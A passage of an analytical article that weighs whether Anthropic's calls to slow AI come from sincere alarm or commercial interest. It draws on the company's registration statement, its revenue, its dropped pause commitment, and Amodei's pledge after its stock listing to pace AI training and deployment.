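Anthropic's own plans are the main evidence that sincere alarm does not fully explain the calls to slow AI. Mowshowitz reads the company's registration statement as presenting AI that helps build better AI as the core of the business, without which Anthropic will lose to its rivals. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had asked the industry in his essay to slow the improvement of AI. He could believe both that the race is dangerous and that Anthropic has to win it, but investors are paying for the race. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent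 of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, which suggests that pausing alone might be costly for the company.

Critics also note that Anthropic's earlier promises weakened as it grew richer. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company dropped its commitment to pause in the same month it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. But its valuation had been rising for years, so almost any decision it made would have coincided with a record high.

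No single motive explains all of this. Advertising explains the shelved model poorly, and a wish to keep out rivals explains the opposition to strict rules poorly. Fear of liability doesn't explain the frank posts, and sincere alarm doesn't easily explain the plan to speed up AI research. The mixture of alarm and commercial caution fits best, but its predictions are also the least precise, which makes them easier to fit to the evidence.

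On the day of the listing, Amodei made a promise that could help distinguish between the explanations. He wrote that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe. As quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, the promise doesn't depend on what competitors do. He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

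Shareholders can't easily force him to break it, because the seven founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes. Suppliers may put more pressure on him. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's payments due within 12 months at $69.8 billion, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. But Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the sale of shares, so it could afford to delay a model for several months. If it holds back a finished model that customers want while a rival sells a similar one, it will be much harder to believe that the call to slow AI was advertising or an attempt to create a barrier to rivals.
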